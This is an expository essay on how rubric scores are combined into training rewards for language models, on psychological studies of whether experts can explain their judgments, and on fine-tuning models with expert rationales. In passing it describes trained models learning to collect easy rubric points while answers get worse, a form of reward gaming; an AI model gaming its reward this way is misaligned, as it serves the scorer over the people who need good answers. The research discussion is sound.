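An answer that ignores the story's constraints scores 0 however surprising it is, while surprise can double the score of an answer that satisfies them. Surprise can still partly compensate for missed constraints, since an answer that half satisfies them with maximum surprise ties with a correct but dull one.

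*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* introduces a method called ProRubric, which applies the same idea to groups of criteria. A model sorts a rubric into two to five groups, which in an emergency case might cover ruling out danger, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. The group earns its combined weight only if every criterion in it holds:

group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

Here each q is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. What the model gains by improving on one criterion now depends on how often it meets the others in the group. In a group of three, if the other two criteria each hold 10% of the time and independently, meeting the third earns the group's weight only 1% of the time. If they each hold 90% of the time, it does so 81% of the time. The model therefore gains little from isolated easy points and a lot from completing a nearly finished group.

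ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as one that voids the group if the answer delays urgent care. To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers tried several changes separately:

| Medical training signal | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
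| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing the weights or shortening the answers made almost no difference. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the scores caused part of the loss. But having a judge read the whole list and give one overall rating did as well as ProRubric and required no grouping. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single overall rating worked best.

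None of these methods brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's 54.1. Some of that gap comes from the untrained model's caution, since its answers were short and missed most of the detailed criteria. But ProRubric still adds up points across groups, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. In science, grouping or rating the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so wording mattered there too.

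Requiring an answer to meet every criterion at once has its own drawback. If a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time, a perfect answer passes five criteria together only 59% of the time. When the researchers put every criterion into one group, about two-thirds of the batches of answers to the same prompt received identical rewards, which gave reinforcement learning no signal about which answer was better.

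### Dependency graphs

Lv and colleagues try to keep the benefit of gates without being so strict. Their method, GEAR, draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. A model builds the graph once for each rubric, before training. The judge then estimates the probability p that an answer meets each criterion, and GEAR reduces that probability if a criterion it depends on probably fails:

adjusted p = p × [q + (1 − q) × λ]

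Here q is the probability that the answer meets the earlier criterion, and λ is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. λ is 0.6 for a weak dependence, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the later criterion applies only if the earlier one is met. A criterion that depends on several others gets one such factor for each. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure that a legal memo uses its evidence well, but only 10% sure that the evidence is accurate. If the credit for using evidence depends strongly on the evidence being accurate, that credit falls from 0.90 to 0.25. If the judge is instead 90% sure that the evidence is accurate, the credit falls only to 0.83.

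GEAR raised the average benchmark score from 66.4 with the plain sum to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. People who compared 250 pairs of answers chose GEAR's in 72.9% of the cases that weren't ties, although they judged how well answers fit the rubric, not whether the medicine or law was correct. The gain on the medical benchmark depended on the real links. GEAR scored 62.9 with them and 55.8 when they were randomly rearranged, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7.

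A strict gate on the same graph scored slightly lower than the plain sum, averaging 64.0 against 64.1. This seems to conflict with the ProRubric results, where strict grouping helped. One likely reason is the number of links. The medical rubrics had about eleven criteria and eleven links each, so one criterion wrongly marked as failed could cancel several later ones. In 300 cases labelled by people, the strict gate kept 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR.

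GEAR excludes links like the editor's, because an unmet condition can reduce credit but never turn a merit into a fault. If restraint earns credit only when the event is violent, the flat party scene correctly earns nothing, but the lively party scene wrongly earns nothing too. A rubric writer could fix this by adding the criterion "the telling is open", credited only when the event is happy. Each good scene would then earn one credit and each bad scene none. But the writer would have to know about the link already, because GEAR can't supply a missing criterion.

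### How much each verdict counts

Other researchers keep the criteria separate but change how much each verdict contributes. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, where questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. They model the chance that an answer of quality z meets a criterion as

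P(met) = Φ(a(z − b))

Here b is the criterion's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best fits the whole pattern of verdicts, assuming that extreme values are rare. Two answers with equal points can therefore get different rewards.

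This method treats the verdicts as independent once the answer's overall quality is known, an assumption much like the one Zou and Xu attribute to every rubric. Yazdani and colleagues checked this and found that overall quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar wording.

The method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over a weighted sum for Qwen3.5-4B. With two other models the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each result comes from one training run. The method also assumes that every criterion becomes easier to meet as quality rises, so meeting one more criterion always raises the reward. This means that it, again, cannot represent the editor's preference. The researchers suggest that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need more than one measure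 of quality.

The judge's confidence can also change how much each criterion counts without anyone noticing. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score each criterion on a continuous scale, based on how much more probable "Yes" is than "No" as the answer to whether the criterion is met. It defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If the gain is 30 for naming the right drug and 5 for a kind tone, naming the drug counts six times as much in an equally weighted sum.

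Giving every criterion the same gain seems the obvious solution, but it made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Fan and colleagues explain this by splitting the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

difference in reward = B + G + E

B reflects how many more criteria one answer meets than the other, G comes from the unequal gains, and E is the remaining variation in the judge's scores. Dividing by each gain equalises the gains and removes G, but it also magnifies E for criteria on which the judge barely distinguishes success from failure.

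They had more success by capping very high and very low scores at limits calculated from each set of answers. This raised the share in exactly the right order to 77.2% with Mistral-7B, and from 84.9% to 85.4% with a stronger judge. A model trained on the capped scores reached 52.2 on WritingBench, compared with 45.8 for one trained on the original scores. However, they define the correct order by the number of criteria each answer meets, so their ranking tests show how to make a sum more accurate but can't show whether summing is the right way to combine the criteria.

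*From Structure to Validity* (2026) casts some doubt on all this work on aggregation. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared ordinary weights, adjusted weights and a tree-shaped rubric. No method was consistently better, and with one judge the adjusted weights improved accuracy by only 0.27 points. But the comparison used rubrics to evaluate answers, not to train a model. Compensation does more damage in training because the model learns to collect the easy points, so both this result and the medical results can be right.

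### Links in fiction and in rationales

None of these experiments tests the kind of link that Zou and Xu care about most. The closest evidence comes from the writing prompts in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where training on the plain sum did not cause a collapse. Appropriateness rose by 16.0 points, and judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model. ProRubric, which combines the criteria differently, did better still, scoring 37.7 on a creative writing benchmark against 35.0 for the sum. Language models did all of this grading, and the models being trained were small, with plenty of room to improve. The results show that training on a sum can improve a weak model's writing, but not that a sum would capture why the kettle works.

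A rationale doesn't automatically preserve a link either. The editor's note does, because it explains that the girl's habit of looking away makes the kettle frightening. But an editor could also write, "The beating is violent and the telling is restrained. I prefer A." That note mentions both qualities without connecting them, and a model could learn from it that restraint is always good. Even a full explanation of why A is better than B covers only the two scenes with a beating. To rule out a general taste for restraint, the note also has to mention a case where restraint would fail, as the editor does with the neighbour at the window.

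The decision-turn reasoning that Zou and Xu recommend states a condition, but they don't report how many of their roughly 100 training explanations include such reasoning. They plan to publish how many explanations touch on craft, on the audience and on real life, but those counts wouldn't show whether the expert connects one topic to another. Counterfactual reasoning would cover the missing cases, but it scored poorly in their test of the dialogue method.

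Free text has a clearer advantage when the editor notices a link that nobody expected, because the editor can write it down without waiting for a form to include it. Someone can then turn the note into a criterion.

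## Whether experts can say how they judge

Zou and Xu's case for rationales depends on two claims. The first is that experts judge qualities in combination, as the editor does when considering the narrator's character to judge whether restraint is a merit. The second is that experts can put those combinations into words if asked the right questions. Psychologists have studied both claims since the 1950s, mostly with doctors, clinicians and students rather than editors.

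### Fitting an equation to a judge

One way to study how someone judges is to ignore what they say about it. A researcher describes many cases by the same set of numbers, asks the judge to rate each case, and finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

predicted rating = constant + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the case and each b is the weight the judge seems to give it. The equation is linear, so it has no term for one fact changing the meaning of another. Psychologists call judgment configural when it depends on such changes. If a judge relies heavily on configural judgment, the equation should predict the ratings badly.

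Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tried this on judgments that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. They had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only the patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Clinicians believed that this task depended heavily on the pattern across the scales, and that adding up single scales would be a very poor substitute.

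Even so, a linear equation's predictions correlated with the typical clinician's ratings at about 0.77. When Goldberg compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses, the typical clinician's ratings correlated at 0.28 and the equation fitted to those ratings at 0.31. The equation was more accurate than the clinician for 25 of the 29 clinicians. Equations fitted to ratings of only 86 patients were more accurate than their clinicians on the remaining patients 72% of the time.

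A formula that researchers use in this field shows how a copy can outperform the original:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ is how well a linear equation predicts the judge's judgments, Rₑ is how well one predicts the true diagnosis, and G is how closely the two equations agree. C is the correlation between the two equations' errors, so it is positive if the judge has some valid skill that a weighted sum leaves out. Goldberg's averages were 0.77 for Rₛ, 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.68 for G and 0.08 for C. With these values, the first part of the formula is about 0.24 and the second is about 0.05.

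Replacing the clinician with the equation removes the second part, a loss of 0.05. But the equation applies the same weights every time, while clinicians get tired, bored and distracted. Perfect consistency sets Rₛ to 1 and raises the first part from 0.24 to 0.31, a gain of 0.07. The clinicians seemed to have a little skill beyond adding up the scales, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than that skill raised it.

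*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that the equation didn't need the clinicians' weights. Random weights with the correct signs gave an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses, and equal weights gave 0.34. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. This fits the later finding by Gunjal and colleagues that removing the importance labels from their rubrics did no harm.

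Dawes cites Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, in which pathologists rated separate features of biopsy slides from 193 patients and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the separate ratings did predict survival. The pathologists' overall judgments lost useful information that they had recorded in the separate ratings, which is the opposite of what Zou and Xu would expect.

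However, Einhorn could use survival as an outside standard to choose the weights and to show that the overall ratings were wrong. An editor's preference for Scene A doesn't predict anything that anyone can check later. An equation could still average out the editor's day-to-day inconsistencies, but if it disagreed with the editor's settled view, the equation would be wrong. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that equations generally outperformed the judges they were derived from, but by more when the standard was an objective outcome than when it was someone's opinion or a test score.

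### Why a good fit can hide a link

An equation can predict almost perfectly and still describe the wrong process. In an experiment from 1961 that both Goldberg and Dawes discuss, Yntema and Torgerson gave ellipses a value based on their size, shape and greyness:

value = ij + jk + ik

The rule consists entirely of interactions, because every term is a product. Yet an equation that adds the three features with equal weights correlates with the true values at 0.97. The equation works because more of any feature always raises the value, and the other features affect only how much it rises. Dawes calls such relationships conditionally monotone and says that linear equations work well for them.

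The editor's preference isn't conditionally monotone, because restraint improves the beating scene but spoils the party scene. A linear equation can still fit such a preference closely if one of the two situations is rare. Suppose the editor judges 100 scenes, of which 96 are grim and 4 are happy, and half of each kind are restrained. An equation that rewards restraint would match the editor's verdicts on all the grim scenes and correlate with the verdicts overall at 0.92, but it would be wrong about every happy scene. A researcher would probably report an excellent fit, and a developer who used the equation as a reward would get a model that writes happy scenes badly.

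In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) avoided this problem by inventing the cases. One stockbroker chose 11 factors for judging a share, such as dividend yield and the trend in profit margin. Slovic gave each factor two levels and constructed 128 imaginary companies that combined the levels evenly. The broker and a colleague then rated each company on a nine-point scale, from strongly recommending against buying to strongly recommending it.

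| Measure | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by single factors | 72% | 80% |
| Variance explained by interactions | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions as a share of all effects on the average rating | 27% | 19% |

The interactions look negligible in the second row but substantial in the third. Variance depends on the square of an effect, so an interaction that moves the rating a third as far as a single factor explains only a ninth as much variance. Slovic thinks the third row better describes the brokers' thinking. Two of the interactions also took almost the same form in both brokers' ratings, which is unlikely to be chance.

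One of Broker A's interactions has the same structure as the editor's preference. A high dividend yield made a share more attractive when the profit margin was falling and less attractive when it was rising. Broker A explained that a good dividend compensates for poor prospects, while a growing company that pays out a lot may not be investing enough in growth. So at least some experts judge in a way that no weighted sum of separate scores can represent.

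*Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyses the clinicians' ratings that Goldberg studied in Meehl's data, using equations that include scatter, meaning how widely a patient's scores vary across the scales. These equations fit the ratings better than the linear one. According to the paper, earlier attempts to detect nonlinear judgment failed because researchers lacked good nonlinear models to test. Goldberg's own results also hint at nonlinear judgment. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings, which removes much of the inconsistency, correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, while the linear equation fitted to that average correlated at only 0.33.

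*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), the largest summary of this work, collected results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. The judges' accuracy averaged 0.55, and that of linear equations fitted to their judgments averaged 0.64. C, which measures valid skill that the equations miss, averaged only 0.05. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

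The low average for C is weak evidence that interactions don't matter. Many of the experiments reported no value for C. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for these, which was reasonable given how the experimenters had constructed the tasks but lowers the average. C also misses any interaction that a judge uses consistently but that doesn't help predict the outcome. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. This fits the common view, which Ganzach describes, that experts are more likely than novices to let one attribute change the weight of another. But experts may also have used information that the researchers left out of their equations, which would raise C without any interaction.

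These results support a weaker version of Zou and Xu's first claim. Experts sometimes let one quality change how much another counts, but a weighted sum reproduces most of their verdicts in the fields that psychologists have studied. An editor reading a whole scene has far more to combine than a clinician reading 11 numbers, so such interactions may matter more in fiction, though none of these studies tested that.

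### Knowing more than one can tell

Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008), in *Information integration in multiple cue judgment*, propose that people can consciously work out the separate effect of each feature and add the effects up, but rely on their memory of similar cases when features interact. If this is right, rationales would tend to miss how features interact. An editor can easily explain that a scene is vivid or slow, but may know how vividness depends on the narrator only from having read thousands of scenes.

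The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. Slovic repeats a story about a radiologist, famous for accurate diagnoses, who was asked why a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour and replied, "Because it looks like it!"

Police can help a witness reconstruct a face by offering pictures of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. Polanyi considered the objection that the witness could therefore have conveyed what they knew all along, given better means. He replied that the witness still can't say how they match a remembered nose to the right picture. Zou and Xu cite Polanyi but argue that experts can express such knowledge under the right conditions, which their dialogue is meant to provide. However, the witness succeeds by choosing between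 pictures, which is closer to a pairwise comparison than to an explanation.

Zou and Xu's view that experts skip steps when they explain draws on the "expert blind spot", a term from Nathan and Petrosino's *Expert Blind Spot Among Preservice Teachers* (2003). Nathan and Petrosino asked 48 trainee teachers what makes algebra problems hard. Those who knew more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems, although pupils often find the story problems easier. The study shows only that knowing a subject well can make it harder to see it as a beginner does, not that experts can't report their own reasoning. It is still a good reason to have someone less expert check an explanation for missing steps.

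Nisbett and Wilson (1977) presented more direct evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

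In another of their experiments, which is closer to an editor's work, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts didn't detectably change how moving students found the extract. Yet most students who had read the descriptions said these had increased its effect, and students who hadn't read them predicted the same. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a reaction often apply a theory about what would plausibly cause it instead of observing the actual cause, and that an outsider could apply the theory just as well.

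This is a reason to doubt the editor's note about the kettle. The editor says that the girl's turning away makes her fear clear, which is what a well-read person would expect an editor to say. But the *Rabbit, Run* result is a little unfair to the students, because each of them read only one version and couldn't observe what the missing or added passage did. An editor with two drafts is in a better position, although Scenes A and B differ in so many ways that the editor still can't isolate the kettle's effect.

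### When giving reasons changes the verdict

Asking people to explain a judgment may change their verdict, as well as produce an inaccurate explanation. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very poor. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others answered unrelated questions. Then everyone rated the jams. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed their reasons correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

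Wilson and Schooler think people asked for reasons focus on what is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their preferences to match. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing psychology courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

In the kitchen scene, the blows and the blood in Scene B are easy to praise, while the effect of the kettle is hard to describe. An editor who has to write a justification before choosing might therefore favour B. The simplest way to prevent this is to record the verdict before asking for reasons, though that doesn't make the reasons accurate.

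The students were not expert tasters, and expertise may reduce the problem. In *The Disruptive Effects of Explaining Attitudes* (1989), Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found that giving reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about a subject more than those of people who knew a lot. Similarly, in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996), Melcher and Schooler found that describing a wine made untrained wine drinkers worse at recognising it later but had no such effect on trained experts. A plausible reason is that experts have a vocabulary that fits what they perceive. Literary editors also have such a vocabulary, though it may fit plot better than it fits the sound of a sentence.

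### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Ericsson and Simon accepted much of this evidence but argued that it doesn't discredit every kind of verbal report. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people afterward why they had done something, when those people had either forgotten the relevant information or never been aware of it. People then have to infer an answer, but they don't need to infer causes when they simply say what they are thinking during a task.

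*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a later review by Fox, Ericsson and Best, supports the distinction. It combined 94 studies that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, but asking people to explain themselves changed it, usually for the better. Many of these tasks were problems with a correct answer, where careful reasoning helps, so the improvement doesn't contradict the jam experiment. In both lines of research, explaining a judgment could alter it.

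Thinking aloud has produced useful data before. Slovic describes how Benjamin Kleinmuntz recorded clinical psychologists and neurologists talking through their diagnoses in the 1960s, then turned the recordings into computer programs that imitated the experts. The programs were branching trees, in which one finding determined what the next one meant. Other researchers, who fitted equations to experts' ratings, had found little evidence of such dependence. Slovic didn't know whether the experts in those studies judged more simply or the researchers' methods couldn't detect the dependence.

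Ericsson and Simon's theory also implies that highly skilled people may be unable to explain some of their judgments. When practice has made a process automatic, its intermediate steps no longer pass through conscious attention, so the person can report only the result. An editor who sees at once that Scene B fails might say only "no."

Written rationales are explanations, and so is much of what the BC Protocol records, even though the expert answers aloud. When the questioner keeps asking why a scene works, the expert may be building a better theory of the scene without reporting anything that happened while reading it. A developer who wants a report of the reading itself would have to record the expert during the first reading and interrupt only to remind them to keep talking.

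Counterfactual questions ask the expert to judge something new. If an editor is asked whether the kettle would still work in the scene with a forty-year-old narrator, they don't have to remember how they judged the original. Their answer is more trustworthy if they read a rewritten scene than if they imagine one, since an imagined reaction is again a prediction based on a theory. A useful record would therefore keep separate the remarks made during reading, the verdict, the later explanation and the reactions to altered scenes, so that anyone training a model on them could tell them apart.

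### Rubrics depend on the same ability

An expert who writes a rubric also has to put standards into words, usually without a particular answer to react to. Slovic's Broker A gave an elaborate reason for including each of the 11 factors, but only six had a significant effect of their own on the broker's ratings. A rubric based on the broker's advice would have included several criteria that made little or no measurable difference to those ratings.

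Slovic also asked each broker to divide 100 points among the factors according to how much each had mattered. Broker A's points came close to the importance Slovic calculated from the size of each factor's effects, including its interactions. Broker B's points matched that measure less closely. Both brokers' points differed greatly from a second measure, based on variance. Slovic took this as a sign that the first measure was better, reasoning that experts should have some insight into their own weights. That reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes the self-knowledge the comparison was supposed to test.

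Broker A did better when Slovic displayed the interactions as graphs and asked for an explanation. Broker A's account of dividend yields and profit margins is clear enough to write straight into a rubric. But Broker A may have been explaining the graph rather than the ratings. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches, and otherwise readily explained a choice they hadn't made. Slovic could have tested for this by including a false graph and seeing whether Broker A explained it just as fluently.

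Dawes's research supports rubrics in one respect. Experts writing a rubric say what to look for, which Dawes thinks they know, and a formula does the combining. In a rationale, they have to explain how they combined everything themselves, which is probably harder to report. But the rubric's advantage holds only where the formula suits the judgment, and an expert who can't state a link between two qualities can't write it into a criterion either.

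### Testing a rationale on altered cases

It is easier to test whether an editor's explanation describes how they judge than whether it reports what happened in their mind, which may be impossible to settle. If the editor's note captures their reasons for preferring one scene over another, a reader who has only the note and the two original scenes should be able to predict the editor's verdict when the scenes change.

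A researcher would write several altered versions of both scenes and ask the editor to choose between each new pair. Readers who haven't seen the editor's choices would then try to predict them. One group would have the editor's note, another only the original verdict, and a third a fluent note by a language model that also ends in a preference for A. If the editor's note is informative, the first group should predict most accurately. The table compares what a reader might predict from the editor's note and from a vaguer one.

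| Change to both scenes | Prediction from the editor's note | Prediction from "I prefer restraint" |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour at the window tells the story | B | A |
| In earlier chapters, the girl stares at whatever frightens her | B, or a weaker preference for A | A |
| A telephone rings instead of the kettle boiling | A | A |

The third change matters as much as the first two. If every change reversed the verdict, or none did, readers could do well by predicting the same effect every time. The researcher therefore needs both kinds of change, and should let the editor's choices determine which changes mattered.

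The test has to keep the note from influencing the editor's later choices. An editor who has just written that a neighbour would need more of the violence may choose B to be consistent. One solution is to have the editor judge the altered pairs first, mixed with pairs from other stories, and write the note about the original pair later. But the altered pairs may then influence the note, so a more careful study would try both orders with different editors. Each editor should also judge some pairs twice. If they reverse themselves a fifth of the time, even a perfect description of their standards will fail to predict many of their choices.

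This test would take a moderate amount of work. A researcher would need roughly 150 independent predictions with the note and 150 without it to have a good chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 60% to 75%. Slovic's brokers each judged 128 companies in about ten hours, though an editor would need longer to judge 128 pairs of scenes.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, checking whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. The explanations often led to wrong predictions, and those that people found more plausible were no more accurate. This is a reason to doubt evaluations like Zou and Xu's, in which judges rate only how complete or natural a rationale seems.

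An explanation that the editor made up after reaching a verdict could still pass the test if it happened to describe the editor's standards correctly. This hardly matters for training data, because a model only needs to learn what the editor would choose. The test also works for a rubric, or for a trace that a model reconstructed from a verdict, so a researcher could compare all three on the same altered scenes.

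## Fine-tuning models on expert reasoning

If people who read the editor's note about the kitchen scene can predict the editor's choices on altered scenes, a developer could fine-tune a model on that note and others like it. But fine-tuning only trains the model to predict the words of the notes, and the model could get better at that without getting better at choosing scenes.

### What the model learns to copy

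Each training example has an input x (the two scenes), a reasoning trace r and a verdict y. Training adjusts the model to minimise

loss = −[log P(r₁ | x) + log P(r₂ | x, r₁) + … + log P(y | x, r)] / T

Here r₁ and r₂ are the first tokens of the trace, and T is the total number of tokens in the trace and verdict. A term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token the expert used. Every token has equal weight, whether it is "the" or the verdict.

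Suppose the trace has 150 tokens and the verdict has one. The model might reduce the loss by 0.5 on each token of the trace by learning the editor's vocabulary and rhythm, for a total of 75 before dividing by T. Going from a coin flip to 90% confidence in the right verdict reduces the loss by only 0.59. Most of the drop in training loss can therefore come from imitating the editor's style.

The trace may also make the verdict obvious before it appears. After "so the restrained scene works better", almost any model can predict "A", so the verdict teaches it almost nothing. The useful part of the trace is the few words where the editor shifts from the beating to the girl's habit of looking away, because a model that makes the same shift on a new scene has learned something about judging. But if the verdict comes first, as in the editor's note, the model must choose before it writes any reasons,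 so the reasons can't help it choose.

Training on the verdict alone uses the loss −log P(y | x), which depends only on the probability the model gives to the expert's choice. A model trained this way may learn a shortcut, such as favouring shorter scenes. Training on an explanation too could correct this, provided the model learns from its content as well as its wording.

### How machines replaced the people who wrote explanations

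The crowd workers' explanations in e-SNLI did not make a classifier more accurate in 2018. Later researchers mostly used explanations written by models instead of people. In STaR (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write its own reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues had a large model write rationales, then trained a small model to produce the answer and the rationale as two separate tasks.

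*Quiet-STaR* (2024) lists three objections to human-written reasoning: it is expensive, it can't teach a model to solve problems the annotators can't, and the model would be unlikely to write it itself. By 2025, developers were fine-tuning small models on long traces from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, sometimes with only about 1,000 questions. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) treats this method as established and practical. According to *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), there is still little guidance on which rationales help which model.

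### Reasons compared with labels alone

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, compared several ways of training on rationales. They used 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as detecting a writer's stance, with about 250,000 rationales written by a commercial model. The table gives average scores on five tasks for Qwen1.5 models of three sizes, measured in billions of parameters.

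| Training | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 62.9 | 78.4 |
| Label only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Rationale, then label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Label, then rationale | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| Label and rationale with separate losses | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

The usual format, a rationale followed by a label, performed worst at every model size. For the last row, the researchers averaged the loss over the label's tokens and over the rationale's tokens separately, then added the two averages, so that a one-word label counted as much as a long rationale. Only this method consistently beat training on labels alone, though the gain shrank from 3.6 points for the smallest model to 0.4 for the largest.

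The poor results come only partly from long rationales crowding out the label. Another 7B model, trained on a mixture of label examples and rationale examples, scored 87.0 when it answered directly and 82.0 when it reasoned first, so writing out the reasoning lowered the score by itself. Shi and colleagues had annotators examine 400 such failures, and most came from misreading part of the text rather than from bad logic. These tasks often depend on one key phrase, and a model that discusses everything has more chances to misread something.

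In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in English. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without rationales from GPT-3.5. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 tasks but raised it by more than 40% on all four sets of arithmetic problems. They tended to help more on harder tasks, and they brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on 12 of the 18 tasks.

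The editor's choice involves weighing competing considerations, so results on tasks with conflicting evidence may be more relevant. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), models had to answer from sources that disagreed, or refuse when an answer wasn't justified. With the least detailed prompt, training on traces beat training on answers alone on every measure for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Answer quality was 11.6 points higher for Llama and 16.8 points higher for Qwen. The largest gain was in the share of refusals that were required, which rose by about 19 points. The trace-trained models were trained on 3% to 6% more examples, too few to account for gains of this size.

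The quality of the reasons matters too. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), models trained only on labels were poor at detecting misinformation. But training on every rationale that led to the right label worked less well than training on a stricter selection about a third as large. This is further evidence that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, a problem also found in the traces that Zhang and colleagues inferred from ratings.

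Training on verdicts can also damage a model's ability to explain itself. In *TLRD* (2026), which tests predictions from tables of data, some models trained on labels predicted well but often gave no reasons when asked for them, or gave malformed answers. When it had to explain its predictions, one of these models, Gemma 3-12B, did worse on a set of dating profiles than it had before training. It classified one employed person as a student because the profile mentioned a "masters program".

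### Zou and Xu's experiment

Zou and Xu tested whether the spoken explanations from their dialogues could make a small model more sensitive to good fiction. They held back 11 of the 105 explanations to monitor training. The model was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't trained to follow instructions.

They trained it with a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries. An adapter of rank 32, the size they used, represents the correction as the product of two thin matrices with 256,000 entries in total. Twelve passes through the data took under six minutes on one graphics processor.

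They built the test themselves. It has 20 literary pairs, each with a better and a worse option for the same decision in a story, and 20 factual pairs as a control. The measure comes from their theory that good choices are hard to predict in isolation but fit their context closely. It starts from a model's average surprise at a passage of n tokens:

H = −[log₂ P(x₁) + … + log₂ P(xₙ)] / n

They calculate H once for the passage alone and once with the preceding story as context. The difference is their estimate of mutual information:

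I = H without context − H with context

In their earlier paper, Zou and Xu measured a passage by the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson at 4.53 bits per token alone and 3.81 in context, so I was 0.72. A deliberately worsened version scored 0.29, which makes the gap between the two 0.43. The result of the fine-tuning experiment is the change in this gap:

change = (I better − I worse) after training − (I better − I worse) before training

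The researchers saved the model after every pass and tested seven of the twelve versions. The p-values are from one-sided tests for improvement only.

| Passes through the data | Literary change | p | Factual change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.54 | 0.273 | −1.37 | 0.727 |
| 3 | +4.12 | 0.226 | −2.34 | 0.676 |
| 4 | +7.87 | 0.049 | −1.64 | 0.551 |
| 5 | +9.58 | 0.041 | −3.04 | 0.689 |
| 6 | +8.41 | 0.095 | −0.97 | 0.580 |
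| 8 | +9.57 | 0.077 | −3.04 | 0.676 |
| 12 | +11.71 | 0.062 | −1.15 | 0.536 |

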